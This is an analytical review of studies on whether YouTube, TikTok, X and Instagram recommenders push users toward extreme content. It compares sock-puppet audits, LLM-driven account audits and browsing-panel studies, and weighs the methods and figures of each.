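This is good evidence that the Alt-right drew much of its commenting audience from the milder channels, but weaker evidence of escalation. The researchers selected people who had no Alt-right comments, so the count could only go up, and they did not run the reverse test of how many Alt-right commenters later moved to milder channels. The media comparison helps, but someone who comments on GQ's videos may care less about politics than someone who comments on Peterson's.

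Mark Ledwich, a software engineer, and Anna Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley, raised other objections in their own audit, *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019). Very few viewers comment (Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views and about ten thousand comments), and those who do may be trolling. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues have a decent answer on trolling. They read 900 randomly chosen comments from the three political groups and found only five that criticized the video. They also argue that commenters are worth studying because Alt-right videos drew nearly one comment for every five views by 2018, but that doesn't show that people who never comment followed the same path.

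A comment doesn't show how its writer found the video. These YouTubers appeared on one another's shows, so a viewer could get from Rogan to a white supremacist by following guests. Both the algorithm-driven and the demand-driven accounts would predict the migration seen in the comments.

To collect recommendations, the researchers crawled YouTube without logging in between May and July 2019. They gathered about 2.47 million video recommendations, which YouTube shows on a video's page, and 14,283 channel recommendations, the related channels listed on a channel's page. From these they built two networks, linking each channel to the channels YouTube recommended from it. They then simulated a visitor who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations, choosing at random but favouring the more frequent ones. They ran this simulation 10,000 times for each starting group.

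With channel recommendations, a simulated visitor who started in the Intellectual Dark Web came across an Alt-lite channel within five steps about 25% of the time. About 4% of visitors who started in the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right, as did about 1.5% of those who started in the Intellectual Dark Web. With video recommendations, even visitors who started in the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right only about 0.05% of the time. That figure overstates the chance, because the simulated visitor could move only among channels the researchers had already selected, and more than three-quarters of the video recommendations led to other channels.

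In practice, Alt-right channels were reachable only through the lists of related channels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report strong evidence of radicalization among users, but say the shortcomings of their recommendation data rule out bold claims about the recommender's contribution. The data include no personalization. They also cover a few months of a year in which YouTube was changing its recommender, so Alt-right content may have been easier to reach earlier. Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*, an article about a later audit, credits Ribeiro with having shown that YouTube drives moderate users to extreme channels. Ribeiro's paper uses comments to show that users moved to those channels, but it doesn't show that YouTube drove them there.

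### The dispute over accounts with no history

Ledwich and Zaitsev reached the opposite conclusion about recommendations. They categorized 816 channels that had, with some exceptions, over ten thousand subscribers and devoted more than 30% of their content to politics. Their 18 detailed labels included "conspiracy", "white identitarian", "anti-SJW" (critics of social justice activism) and "partisan left". A program collected the recommendations beside these channels' videos every day, and the researchers added up the flow of recommendations from each category to the others. They report that YouTube favoured mainstream media and cable news over independent channels, and also favoured left-leaning or neutral channels. They argue that the recommender "actively discourages" visits to radicalizing content.

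The program visited YouTube as an anonymous user with no watch history. Ledwich and Zaitsev knew this was a limitation but did not expect drastically different results for logged-in users, since it would be odd for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to them. But the same criteria can produce different results, because the main input to the ranking is the user's past behaviour. Without it, the models can only rely on what visitors in general tend to click.

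Narayanan, who had spent a year studying YouTube radicalization with his students, made this objection on Twitter shortly after the paper appeared. Tufekci was blunter. Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization* reproduces her tweet laughing at "anyone pretending to study recommendation algorithms without being logged in". Ledwich and Zaitsev replied that they had real-world confirmation because conspiracy theorists were complaining that YouTube was sending traffic to Fox News. Those complaints fit their finding about cable news, but they don't show what YouTube recommends to a conspiracy theorist's existing fans.

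Ledwich's better reply, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review, was that much of the research cited for the radicalization theory also rests on anonymous data. He was right, and Horta Ribeiro's recommendation map is an example. Tubefilter (2020), which covers online video, called both audits fatally flawed as a basis for conclusions about recommendations.

"Fatally" seems too strong to me only if the paper's claim is narrowed, as McCann did in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*. He rewrote the abstract so that the findings applied only to people who are new to YouTube and have no viewing history. The narrower result is useful because it suggests that in 2019 a newcomer who opened a political video was more likely to be sent toward cable news than toward white nationalists. Tufekci's worry was about what happens later, once YouTube has a viewing history to learn from.

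### One hundred thousand trained accounts

The obvious remedy is to give the accounts a watch history. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) did this with 100,000 sock puppets. Each one watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, drawn at random from one of five categories ranging from very left to very right. The sock puppets were not signed in, because Google requires phone verification, but YouTube can also personalize recommendations through cookies. Ledwich and Zaitsev's audit was also done without signing in, but its accounts had no watch history.

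To assign an ideology to a video, the researchers looked at who shared it on Twitter. They had a list of well-known partisan figures and counted how many on the left ($L$) and on the right ($R$) the people tweeting the video followed. The video's slant is

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

which runs from −1 to +1. If the people who shared a video follow 36 right-wing figures and 4 left-wing ones, its slant is 32/40, or +0.8. Anything from +0.6 up counts as very right, and anything between −0.2 and +0.2 as centre. The advantage over labelling whole channels is that one channel's videos can have different scores. The drawback is that the scale measures how partisan a video's audience is. A tax speech by a mainstream senator could score +0.9 if only committed conservatives shared it.

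After training, each sock puppet opened the YouTube homepage. The first recommended video was left or very left 77% of the time for very-left puppets, and right or very right 81.7% of the time for very-right puppets. Over the first eight videos, these shares fell to 57.2% and 68.7%. Videos from the right made up 16.2% of the top recommendations to very-left puppets, while videos from the left made up 8.3% of those to very-right puppets. Recommendations to puppets trained on centrist videos also tilted right, with 44.4% of the top ones right or very right.

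The homepage reflected what the puppets had watched, which is ordinary personalization. To look for a rabbit hole, the researchers started each puppet on a randomly chosen training video and had it follow the "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row. By the end, very-right puppets received about 37% more very-right videos than at the start. Very-left puppets received roughly the same share of very-left videos throughout.

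The videos hardly became more extreme on the slant scale. The average slant of very-right videos shown to very-right puppets rose from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of very-left videos shown to very-left puppets went from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues consider these changes too small to matter politically, and they found no such movement for the three more moderate groups. But they calculated each average only from videos in the puppet's own category. A centrist puppet's average had to stay between −0.2 and +0.2, whatever else YouTube showed it, so the lack of movement in that group was almost guaranteed. Definitions like this considerably affect findings in this literature. Megan Brown of New York University, whose team found few rabbit holes, told the journalist Julia Angwin that the team counted a rabbit hole only when content passed a threshold based on the outer 5% at each end of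 the ideological distribution.

Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations to channels they call problematic, using a list of 4,150 channels compiled mostly from earlier studies, including Horta Ribeiro's and Ledwich and Zaitsev's. The share of these recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to a peak of 2.5% at the tenth. The shares calculated for this report from totals over the whole trail are even smaller.

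| Sock puppets trained on | Recommendations collected | To problematic channels | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very-left videos | 1,650,151 | 17,374 | 1.05% |
| Left videos | 1,634,174 | 15,132 | 0.93% |
| Centre videos | 1,598,058 | 16,101 | 1.01% |
| Right videos | 1,560,922 | 19,239 | 1.23% |
| Very-right videos | 1,535,263 | 22,146 | 1.44% |

A very-right history raised the share by less than half a percentage point over a centrist one, a relative increase of more than 40%. Some of the gap between left and right may also exist because most channels on the list lean right.

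The most widely repeated figure is that 36.1% of sock puppets met at least one problematic recommendation, ranging from 32% for the left and centre groups to 40% for the very-right group. The abstract calls these puppets "users", but they aren't a sample of YouTube's users. The researchers chose how many to train in each category, and each puppet accepted 20 suggestions in a row. A puppet was counted if even one of the dozens of recommendations it received was problematic.

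"Problematic" is also a broad category. It includes the Intellectual Dark Web, socialists and religious conservatives alongside QAnon and white identitarians, so a suggestion to watch Ben Shapiro counts the same as one to watch Richard Spencer. The study probably also undercounts problematic channels deeper in the trail, because the researchers' lists covered fewer of the channels the puppets reached there. About 38% of channels at the first step were on the lists in some category, including harmless ones, compared with about 22% at the twentieth. Haroon and colleagues think this drop in coverage explains why the measured problematic share falls after the tenth step.

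### TikTok in 2025 and 2026

YouTube's "up next" chain is easy to automate because the account only has to accept each recommendation. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, has no such chain. Users swipe through videos, and the signal is which ones they linger on, like or save. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to decide how accounts responded to each video. Each of the 68 accounts had a topic and a stance, for instance that vaccines are harmful. GPT-4.1 read each video's title, description and audio transcript and judged whether the video matched. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and swiped past the others after a second or two.

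The topics were the flat earth, vaccination, climate change and US politics, each with a stance for and against, plus cooking as a neutral interest. The accounts first searched for 25 videos matching their assigned interest. After a day's pause, they browsed the For You page for up to an hour a day, most of them for 15 days. Thirty-two accounts trained on both cooking and a polarizing topic. Their feeds became almost entirely cooking videos, even after the researchers trained them again on the polarizing topic.

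A second group of 32 accounts trained only on the polarizing topic, though they still liked cooking videos when TikTok showed them any. The eight accounts interested in climate change received six videos about it in total. The vaccine accounts received 126 and the flat-earth accounts 735, but cooking videos eventually displaced both topics. The eight US politics accounts received 5,117, and politics quickly settled at about 60% to 80% of their feeds.

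TikTok's recommender did not consistently feed fringe interests in the audit by Pecher and colleagues. An account trained on anti-vaccine videos saw hardly any more of them. The flat-earth accounts were a partial exception. Those trained on videos promoting the theory received far more videos on the subject than those trained on videos debunking it, but after about five days they were seeing more cooking videos than flat-earth ones. The researchers doubt that popularity alone explains the pattern, since vaccine and politics hashtags have similar numbers of uses. They can't tell whether TikTok suppresses misinformation topics on purpose. The design also doesn't show what would have happened to a flat-earther with no interest in cooking.

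Accounts trained on political videos from one side, left or right, mostly received more videos from that side, and the imbalance did not grow over the 15 days. Four more accounts, run in January 2026, liked videos from both sides equally and received mostly left-leaning ones. Earlier audits of TikTok around the 2024 election had found a push toward the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may explain their result. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat any single audit as a description of how TikTok works in general. They also labelled political videos only as left or right, so a feed could have moved from campaign clips to calls for violence without changing their numbers.

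### AI agents on X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, gave the language model a larger role. They ran 1,120 accounts on X, 80 for each of 14 personas, from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each persona had an age, gender, race, education, location and one of nine political types from a Pew Research Center survey. GPT-4o, prompted with the account's persona, read each post and chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it.

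Unlike the YouTube audits, this one has a comparison feed for every account. Each account browsed X's algorithmic For You feed in half of its sessions and the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order, in the other half. The last column below shows the share in the Following feed after applying the reported percentage change.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You feed | Implied share of For You feed |
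| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | 6.1% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | 18.5% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | 5.4% |

Averaged across accounts, the largest relative increase, for toxic posts, amounts to about three extra posts in every 200. Left-leaning accounts got 80% more toxic posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while right-leaning accounts got no more. Right-leaning posts rose by more than 20% for both groups. If the recommender were only giving people their own side's politics, left-leaning accounts should not have received extra right-wing posts, so this looks more like a general tilt in what X was promoting that month. Engagement ranking could also explain it, if angry posts from the other side draw reactions, but the audit did not test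 why the posts ranked where they did.

Because 80 accounts shared each persona, the researchers could also change one visible detail, such as the birth date, while keeping the behaviour the same. On average this changed little. The effects for individual personas went in different directions, and 26 of 252 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Morosini and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

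The For You feed orders posts differently from the Following feed and also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the percentages measure the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone. All the accounts were new, and GPT-4o may like posts that a real person matching the persona would not. The researchers argue that any such difference cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This is true for the birth-date comparison but only partly true for the comparison between feeds, because GPT-4o's likes helped determine what the For You feed contained.

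### Two accounts on Instagram

In June 2026 the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, published a much smaller test in *Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026). In May, researchers opened two new Instagram accounts, one that followed mainstream wellness creators and one that followed fitness creators. They browsed with each for three 45-minute sessions and engaged only with mainstream posts. By the group's own labels, 32.2% of 59 "classifiable" videos on the wellness account and 24% of 71 on the fitness account contained coded or explicit antisemitism. Some of the videos were translated Hitler speeches.

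The group archived the videos, and there is no reason to doubt that Instagram showed them. A platform that serves Hitler speeches to a new fitness account has a problem, but the group concluded much more than this. Marks writes that the overlap between the two accounts suggests a deeper failure in Instagram's architecture. He told JNS (*Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says*) that users who engage with normal self-improvement posts are "algorithmically guided" toward antisemitic narratives.

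Two accounts cannot support that conclusion. The 130 videos are not independent observations, because what an account sees next depends on what it did before, so an early accident can affect everything that follows. There was also no comparison account, such as one that followed cooks or nobody. Without one, the test can't show whether Instagram led the accounts from fitness to antisemitism or was showing antisemitic videos to new accounts in general that week.

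The percentages are also hard to interpret because the "classifiable" total apparently leaves out ordinary posts. The researchers recorded nothing from the fitness account on the first day, although it browsed for 45 minutes and presumably saw many videos. If the total does leave out ordinary posts, 24% is the antisemitic share of videos that were already conspiratorial or anti-establishment, and the share of the whole feed was lower by an unknown amount. All 17 of the fitness account's antisemitic videos came from one session.

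The rule of not engaging may also have failed, because a researcher has to watch a video long enough to recognize coded antisemitism and save the link. Instagram's ranking uses predictions of how long a user will watch, so those extra seconds could have counted as interest. Pecher and colleagues' accounts skipped unwanted videos after a second or two to avoid signaling interest.

### What a fixed rule leaves out

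Even the largest of these audits measures only what a recommender offers to a set pattern of behaviour. What people watch also depends on how they choose among the suggestions, and small differences in choosing matter a lot. The highest problematic share that Haroon and colleagues found was 2.5%. If a page shows 20 suggestions and problematic ones are scattered independently at that rate, about 40% of such pages contain at least one. A viewer who picks at random would then click on a problematic video 2.5% of the time, while a viewer who clicks on one whenever it appears would do so about 40% of the time from the same recommendations.

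An audit whose bots choose recommendations at random or always accept them can exaggerate the risk for someone who would scroll past extreme content. It can also understate the risk for someone who seeks that content out, especially because that person's clicks would change the next page of suggestions. Researchers have since tried to reduce these errors with bots that copy real people's viewing histories.

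These audits cannot measure whether recommendations change people's minds. Morosini and colleagues' personas kept the same instructions for all 24 days, because comparing the accounts requires them to behave identically. A progressive agent therefore stayed just as progressive, whatever X showed it. Haroon and colleagues say that they could not study attitudes, and that they have no data on what real users click when YouTube shows them the same suggestions.

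## Browsing records of real viewers

Panel studies provide data on what real people click on, which Haroon and colleagues lacked. A research company recruits people who let software log the web pages they open and how long they spend on each. Researchers then label the videos in the logs.

The logs also give clues about how people find videos, because they record the page each person had open just before, called the referrer. Suppose a man's log contains a Facebook post at 20:14, a far-right video at 20:15 and another video from the same channel at 20:31. He probably reached the first video through a link on Facebook and found the second on YouTube. But the log doesn't show whether YouTube suggested the second video, whether he clicked on a link in a video description, or whether he had already planned to watch it. Some researchers therefore also save a copy of the page, including the suggestions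 on it. Some also survey the participants to compare what they watch with what they believe.

### Four years of browsing by 300,000 Americans

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) uses logs from a panel that the audience-measurement company Nielsen runs to represent the US population. The logs cover desktop browsing, on YouTube and the rest of the web, from January 2016 to December 2019. In total, 309,813 panelists opened at least one YouTube page, and together they viewed videos about 21.4 million times. They averaged 69 views each, so there is little data on a typical person.

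The researchers took channel labels from the audits by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev, and merged them into six categories: far left, left, centre, anti-woke, right and far right. The anti-woke channels mostly belong to the Intellectual Dark Web or to critics of social justice activism. Many of their hosts call themselves apolitical or liberal, but some invite far-right guests and leave them mostly unchallenged. The researchers therefore looked for two routes to the far right, one through YouTube's recommendations and one through these channels.

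YouTube no longer had data on a fifth of the videos in the logs. Some were missing because YouTube had banned their channels, such as the conspiracy outlet InfoWars, so leaving them all out would have removed some of the content the study was about. The researchers instead trained classifiers to guess the missing labels from clues such as the other videos in the same sitting and the political leaning of the news sites the person visited before and after.

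News made up 11% of YouTube viewing, mostly from mainstream sources in the centre or on the left. Far-right viewers were a small and stable percentage of news viewers. Their number fell slightly over the four years while total far-right watch time rose slightly, so the average far-right viewer watched more. The anti-woke audience was also small, but both its size and its watch time grew.

For each month, Hosseinmardi and colleagues also took everyone who had watched at least a minute of the labelled channels and grouped them by what they watched. The groups closely matched the six categories, and the typical member of each devoted more than 90% of their political viewing to one category. Most people stayed in the same group from month to month. People who watched anti-woke channels also tended to visit far-right websites, but the researchers found no clear evidence that these channels led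 viewers to the far right.

### Looking for the recommender in the logs

The panel's logs contain no recommendations, so the researchers had to look for indirect signs of the recommender's influence. Emma Arsekin explains the reasoning in a summary for general readers, published by Penn's Computational Social Science Lab under the paper's title, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*.

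Only 36% of far-right video views came straight after another video, and nearly 55% came from other websites, a search or YouTube's homepage. If recommendations were the main route to these videos, most views should have come straight after another video. But YouTube fills its homepage with recommendations, so a view that began with one of them would count here as evidence against the recommender. Conversely, some of the 36% may have come from a link in a description or a playlist. The share that came from recommendations could therefore be higher or lower than 36%.

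The researchers also checked whether extreme content becomes more common during a session, which they defined as a run of YouTube pages with gaps of up to 60 minutes after a video and 10 minutes after any other YouTube page. Far-right videos turned up less often late in a session, the opposite of what we would expect if each suggestion were a little more extreme than the last. Videos in the other five political categories also became less common, because people drifted toward content that wasn't news. This is good evidence against a rabbit hole that develops over an evening, but much weaker evidence against one that develops over a year, since a person who watches two videos a night, each night's a little more extreme than the last, never has a long session.

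Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compared viewing on YouTube with browsing elsewhere. They expected that if the recommender drove radicalization, people would consume more radical content on YouTube than off it. Instead, people's tastes on YouTube matched their tastes on the rest of the web, and viewers of anti-woke, right and far-right channels also visited far-right sites. The researchers conclude that YouTube is one part of a larger news diet that people choose for themselves.

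A correlation between reading far-right websites and watching far-right videos doesn't show which came first. If YouTube had won someone over to the far right in 2016, that person would probably have started reading far-right websites too. The method for guessing missing video labels may also have inflated the correlation, because it used people's news reading to decide what kind of video they had watched. The guessed labels are unlikely to explain the whole correlation, because YouTube still had data on four out of five videos.

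Arsekin adds that the study still observed radicalization in individuals, though she doesn't say how many. Because the study had no survey, this can only mean that their viewing became more extreme. The paper's main results are totals and averages for groups, which would look much the same if a few hundred of the 309,813 people had moved from the centre to the far right while a few hundred others left it. Hosseinmardi was careful on this point, telling the Annenberg School for Communication (2021), "I can't claim that there's no fault for any platform".

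### Who watched extreme channels in 2020

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recruited 1,181 people through the survey company YouGov and had them install a browser extension, which ran from 21 July to 31 December 2020. (This is not the Chen who led the Instagram study.) Whenever a participant watched a video, the extension saved the page. Unlike the Nielsen logs, the saved pages showed the suggestions beside the video, usually about 20, and whether the participant subscribed to the channel.

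The researchers compiled lists of 322 "alternative" and 290 "extremist" channels from earlier research, journalism and monitoring groups. Alternative channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and their hosts include Joe Rogan, Steven Crowder and Candace Owens. The extremist list includes David Duke and Stefan Molyneux. Nearly all the channels on both lists belong to the American right.

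| | Alternative channels | Extremist channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who watched at least one video | 15.4% | 6.1% |
| Share of all video views | 2.96% | 0.51% |
| Participants who account for 80% of the time spent | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Views by subscribers to that channel | 60.8% | 54.7% |
| Views by subscribers to any channel of that type | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| Views that followed a page outside YouTube | 52.4% | 46.6% |

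Chen and colleagues describe the shares of views as similar to the 2019 estimates from the Nielsen panel. Viewing was extremely concentrated. People who watched any extremist videos averaged 8.1 minutes a week on them, but the median was 0.6 minutes. Those who subscribed to no extremist channel averaged about two seconds a week.

The 0.6% of participants who did most of the extremist viewing would be about seven of the 1,181. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the US population, so the actual number may differ, and the confidence interval runs from 0 to 4.6%. The study is good evidence that extremist viewing is concentrated among a few people, but it offers little evidence about what those people are like. Mainstream news viewing was also concentrated, with 3.8% of participants responsible for 80% of views. Joe Rogan alone accounted for 26% of the time spent on alternative channels,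 so the figures for those channels are less concerning to readers who don't consider his show harmful.

Most participants had answered questions about race and gender in a 2018 election survey, so the researchers could compare earlier attitudes with later viewing. One question asked whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. Among the 851 people who had answered these questions, those who scored higher on hostile sexism spent more time on both alternative and extremist channels. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for someone with the lowest score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The interval around the second figure runs from 76 to 1,933 minutes, so the direction of the relationship is much more reliable than its estimated size.

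Racial resentment also predicted this viewing on its own, but not once the researchers accounted for hostile sexism. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84, so their effects are hard to separate. Feelings toward Jews had no association with viewing, which is a little surprising because the list includes David Duke. In *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube*, Dartmouth's account of the study, co-author Brendan Nyhan says the link with hostile sexism suggests that people are seeking the content out.

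External links mattered, but not much more than they did for other videos. About 42% of views of mainstream news videos and 41% of views of everything else also followed a page outside YouTube. The kinds of sites people came from differed more. Alternative social networks such as Gab and 4chan, which have few users, preceded 9.3% of views of extremist videos.

### Counting rabbit holes

Chen and colleagues count a view as a rabbit hole only if it meets four conditions. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

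| Condition | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

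The extension recorded about 1.1 million video views, so the last row represents roughly 100 of them. Views that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel made up 0.002% of the total and came from about a dozen people, 1.0% of participants.

Whether this definition is strict depends on what one thinks a rabbit hole is. A single click is enough, so it counts someone who goes from a cooking video to Joe Rogan and straight back. But it excludes everything that happens after a person subscribes. If a recommendation leads a man to an extremist channel, and he subscribes that night and watches 200 more of its videos on YouTube's recommendation, only the first click counts. The definition also misses people who move to harsher channels of the same type. And the count apparently leaves out clicks on homepage recommendations, because the extension saved the page only when someone watched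 a video.

The saved pages show that YouTube rarely suggested alternative or extremist videos to people watching something else, but often suggested more of them to people already watching such videos. These suggestions were very rare beside mainstream and other videos, which made up 96.4% of views. Beside alternative videos, 47.9% of suggestions were for other alternative videos, and beside extremist videos, 41.1% were for other extremist videos.

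The two audiences responded differently to those suggestions. Alternative or extremist channels made up 54.3% of the suggestions shown beside extremist videos and 73.8% of the suggestions people followed there, so these viewers chose these channels more often than they would have by clicking at random. Beside alternative videos, the figures were 50.3% and 53.7%, close to what random clicking would produce.

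According to the abstract, nonsubscribers rarely see or follow recommendations to these channels. This is true of the average nonsubscriber, since nearly everyone is one. But people with no recorded subscription to an extremist channel received 55.3% of the recommendations to extremist videos and accounted for about half of the cases in which someone followed one. Some of them may have had unrecorded subscriptions, because the extension detected a subscription only when the person watched that channel.

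Chen and colleagues also found that 3.8% of views of extremist videos came directly from an alternative video, while only 0.8% of views of alternative videos came directly from an extremist one. They take this to mean that people rarely move from more extreme to less extreme content in this way. But alternative videos had almost six times as many views, about 2,960 in every 100,000 compared with 510 for extremist videos. Traffic in the two directions was therefore about equal, with about 19 moves toward the extremist channels and 24 away from them per 100,000 views.

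### The supply and demand argument

If most people who watch extremist channels subscribe to them and already hold resentful views, we still need to explain why this audience appeared on YouTube. Munger and Phillips (2022) argue in *Right-Wing YouTube* that it existed before YouTube but had nothing to watch.

On the supply side, they point out that YouTube made political video very cheap to produce. One person with a webcam can make an hour of it in an hour, without persuading a television network to broadcast it. Fans can also pay creators directly, which helps those who offend advertisers. Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month on the crowdfunding site Patreon before he deleted his account. The demand comes from people, many of them men, who have lost work or social ties, have a lot of free time, and would rather watch or listen than read. The comments and live chats offer them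 company as well as politics.

Munger and Phillips support this with public view counts rather than a panel. They divided 35 right-wing channels into conservative, alt-lite and alt-right. Viewing of the alt-lite and alt-right channels rose until 2016 and fell steeply from mid-2017, even though both groups were uploading more videos. Conservative channels kept growing or levelled off. YouTube didn't announce until January 2019 that it would demote far-right content, so that change can't have caused the fall. Munger and Phillips offer a hypothesis that fits these trends: many conservatives had watched the far right because little else on YouTube was close to their views, and left when mainstream conservatives arrived.

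The timing counts against the idea that the recommender steadily pushes people to the right, but the view counts have weaknesses. They are running totals, apparently assigned to the month of upload, so a video from 2014 had four years to gather views and one from mid-2018 had a few months. This can't explain why conservative channels did better over the same period. But when Munger and Phillips collected the counts again in May 2020, older conservative videos had gained so many views that the original pattern was hard to see. By then, 10% of the alt-right videos had disappeared, compared with 1% of the conservative ones. View counts also can't show whether the people who left the alt-right channels moved to the conservative ones.

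Munger and Phillips acknowledge that their trends do not rule out a large effect of recommendations. YouTube may have changed its recommender in ways that hurt the far right before it announced anything, and far-right videos may still radicalize some of their keenest viewers. Munger and Phillips object to treating the "radicalization pipeline" as established, and call it a narrative and not a theory, though they regard Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' comment data as valuable description.

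In their account, the recommender plays a larger role than the phrase "demand-driven" suggests. They list three causes of white nationalist viewing: video is easy to produce, some people already want this material, and YouTube is good at matching those people with the videos. The recommender does much of that matching. In Freitas-Groff's example, a person discovers a channel through a recommendation. The recommender may not have changed what the person wants, but it caused the viewing, so it is also partly responsible for any effect the videos have on that person.

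In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) moves further from the idea of a passive audience, attributing radicalization to fast feedback between creators and audiences, who radicalize each other.

### What the logs leave out

The importance of subscriptions is the best evidence in these studies for the demand-driven account, but a recommendation may have led to the subscription. A woman might have clicked on a suggested video in 2017, liked it and subscribed. In the 2020 data she is a subscriber watching a channel she chose, so her views of it can't meet the definition of a rabbit hole. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a later experimental paper, makes the same point about Chen and colleagues' results. Personal attitudes seem important, but recommendations may still have played a role in first exposing viewers to the channels.

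Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. The 2019 changes make it worse. YouTube claimed that they halved the watch time that "borderline" content and harmful misinformation got from recommendations. If that is right, the study measured a recommender that was less likely to radicalize viewers. Most susceptible people may also have subscribed before the changes, leaving few for the researchers to observe in 2020.

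The resentment scores have the same limitation. They date from late 2018, before the viewing in the study but after whatever the participants had already watched. People's answers were very stable between 2018 and 2020, with a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism. But a correlation mostly reflects whether people keep their places relative to one another. It would stay high if everyone became slightly more resentful, or if a dozen people out of a thousand became much more so, so these figures don't rule out that YouTube changed people's attitudes.

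Neither study recorded viewing on phones, which is another large gap. Nielsen's panel covered desktop computers, and Chen and colleagues' extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox on computers. Munger and Phillips cite YouTube's own figure that 60% of its viewing took place on mobile devices by January 2018. The studies can't show whether people watch more extreme videos or follow more suggestions on their phones.

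People also chose whether to take part, which may have mattered a lot. YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people, of whom 778 (39%) installed the extension. Of another 1,000 people picked for high resentment, only 97 (10%) installed it. Some people may have used other browsers, but the gap suggests that those most likely to watch extremist channels were also the least willing to let researchers monitor them. Weighting can correct for their small number, but not for differences between the resentful people who agreed and those who refused.

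Most of these gaps would lead researchers to undercount rabbit holes, and Chen and colleagues say their counts are a lower bound. Even a perfect log would not show what the same viewer would have watched under other conditions, which is why Hosseinmardi and colleagues later built their counterfactual bots.

### Rare harm on a large platform

A lower bound of 1% could still matter because YouTube has so many users. About 247 million Americans regularly use it, according to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. If its recommendations radicalized 0.1% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 247,000 people.

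Neither panel could easily detect an effect of this size. A sample of 1,181 would contain one such person on average, and about 31% of samples would contain none. The Nielsen panel would contain about 310, but their viewing could go unnoticed in the monthly totals for 300,000 people. The finding of "no evidence" of systematic radicalization is therefore compatible with a quarter of a million cases.

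The true number could also be zero, since the 0.1% is invented. An estimate of the recommender's harm must exclude everyone who would have been radicalized anyway. If 200,000 of the 247,000 would have found the same channels through friends or Facebook, the recommender is responsible for 47,000.

Chen and colleagues' results give a firmer starting point for estimating exposure, though not radicalization. In about five months, 1.0% of participants followed a recommendation to an extremist channel. If participants were typical of all users, that would be roughly 2.5 million Americans, with a confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.4 million. Most of them probably watched very little. If one in a thousand of those 2.5 million adopted extreme views as a result, the total would be 2,500 people, and if one in ten did, it would be 250,000. The browsing data don't help to choose between those rates.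 The same calculation would apply to people whom recommendations lead away from extremist channels.

Chen and colleagues write that even low levels of algorithmic amplification can do damage across so many users and over time. According to Dartmouth's account, they also warn that the findings do not exonerate the platform. Nyhan's complaint there is only partly about recommendations to new viewers, which he accepts may be infrequent. He also objects that YouTube is still "hosting it for free and funneling it to subscribers".

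## Designs that separate the recommender from the viewer's choices

Haroon and colleagues' sock puppets, which followed every recommendation, encountered problematic channels more often after ten steps than after one. But very few people in the browsing panels reached extreme channels by following recommendations. Both results can be right, because the sock puppets followed a fixed rule while people in the panels decided for themselves what to watch.

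### One sidebar, three viewers

Suppose YouTube shows ten videos beside the one that is playing, one of the ten is extreme, and every viewer clicks on exactly one. Each video has a weight for how much it appeals to the viewer, and the chance that the viewer clicks on it is its weight divided by the sum of all ten weights. A bot that picks at random is equivalent to a viewer who gives every video a weight of 1, so it picks the extreme one 10% of the time. A reluctant viewer who gives the extreme video a tenth of the weight of each of the others would click on it 0.1/9.1 of the time, or 1.1%. An eager viewer who gives it five times the weight of each of the others would click on it 5/14 of the time, or 36%.

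| Viewer | Weight on an extreme video | One extreme video in ten | Two in ten | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random bot | 1 | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Reluctant viewer | 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Eager viewer | 5 | 36% | 56% | 0% |

An auditor who ran the bot on the sidebar with one extreme video would correctly report that 10% of clicks led to something extreme. A researcher whose panel had 99 reluctant viewers for every eager one would also be correct in reporting 1.4%, with about a quarter of the clicks on extreme videos coming from the eager 1% of viewers.

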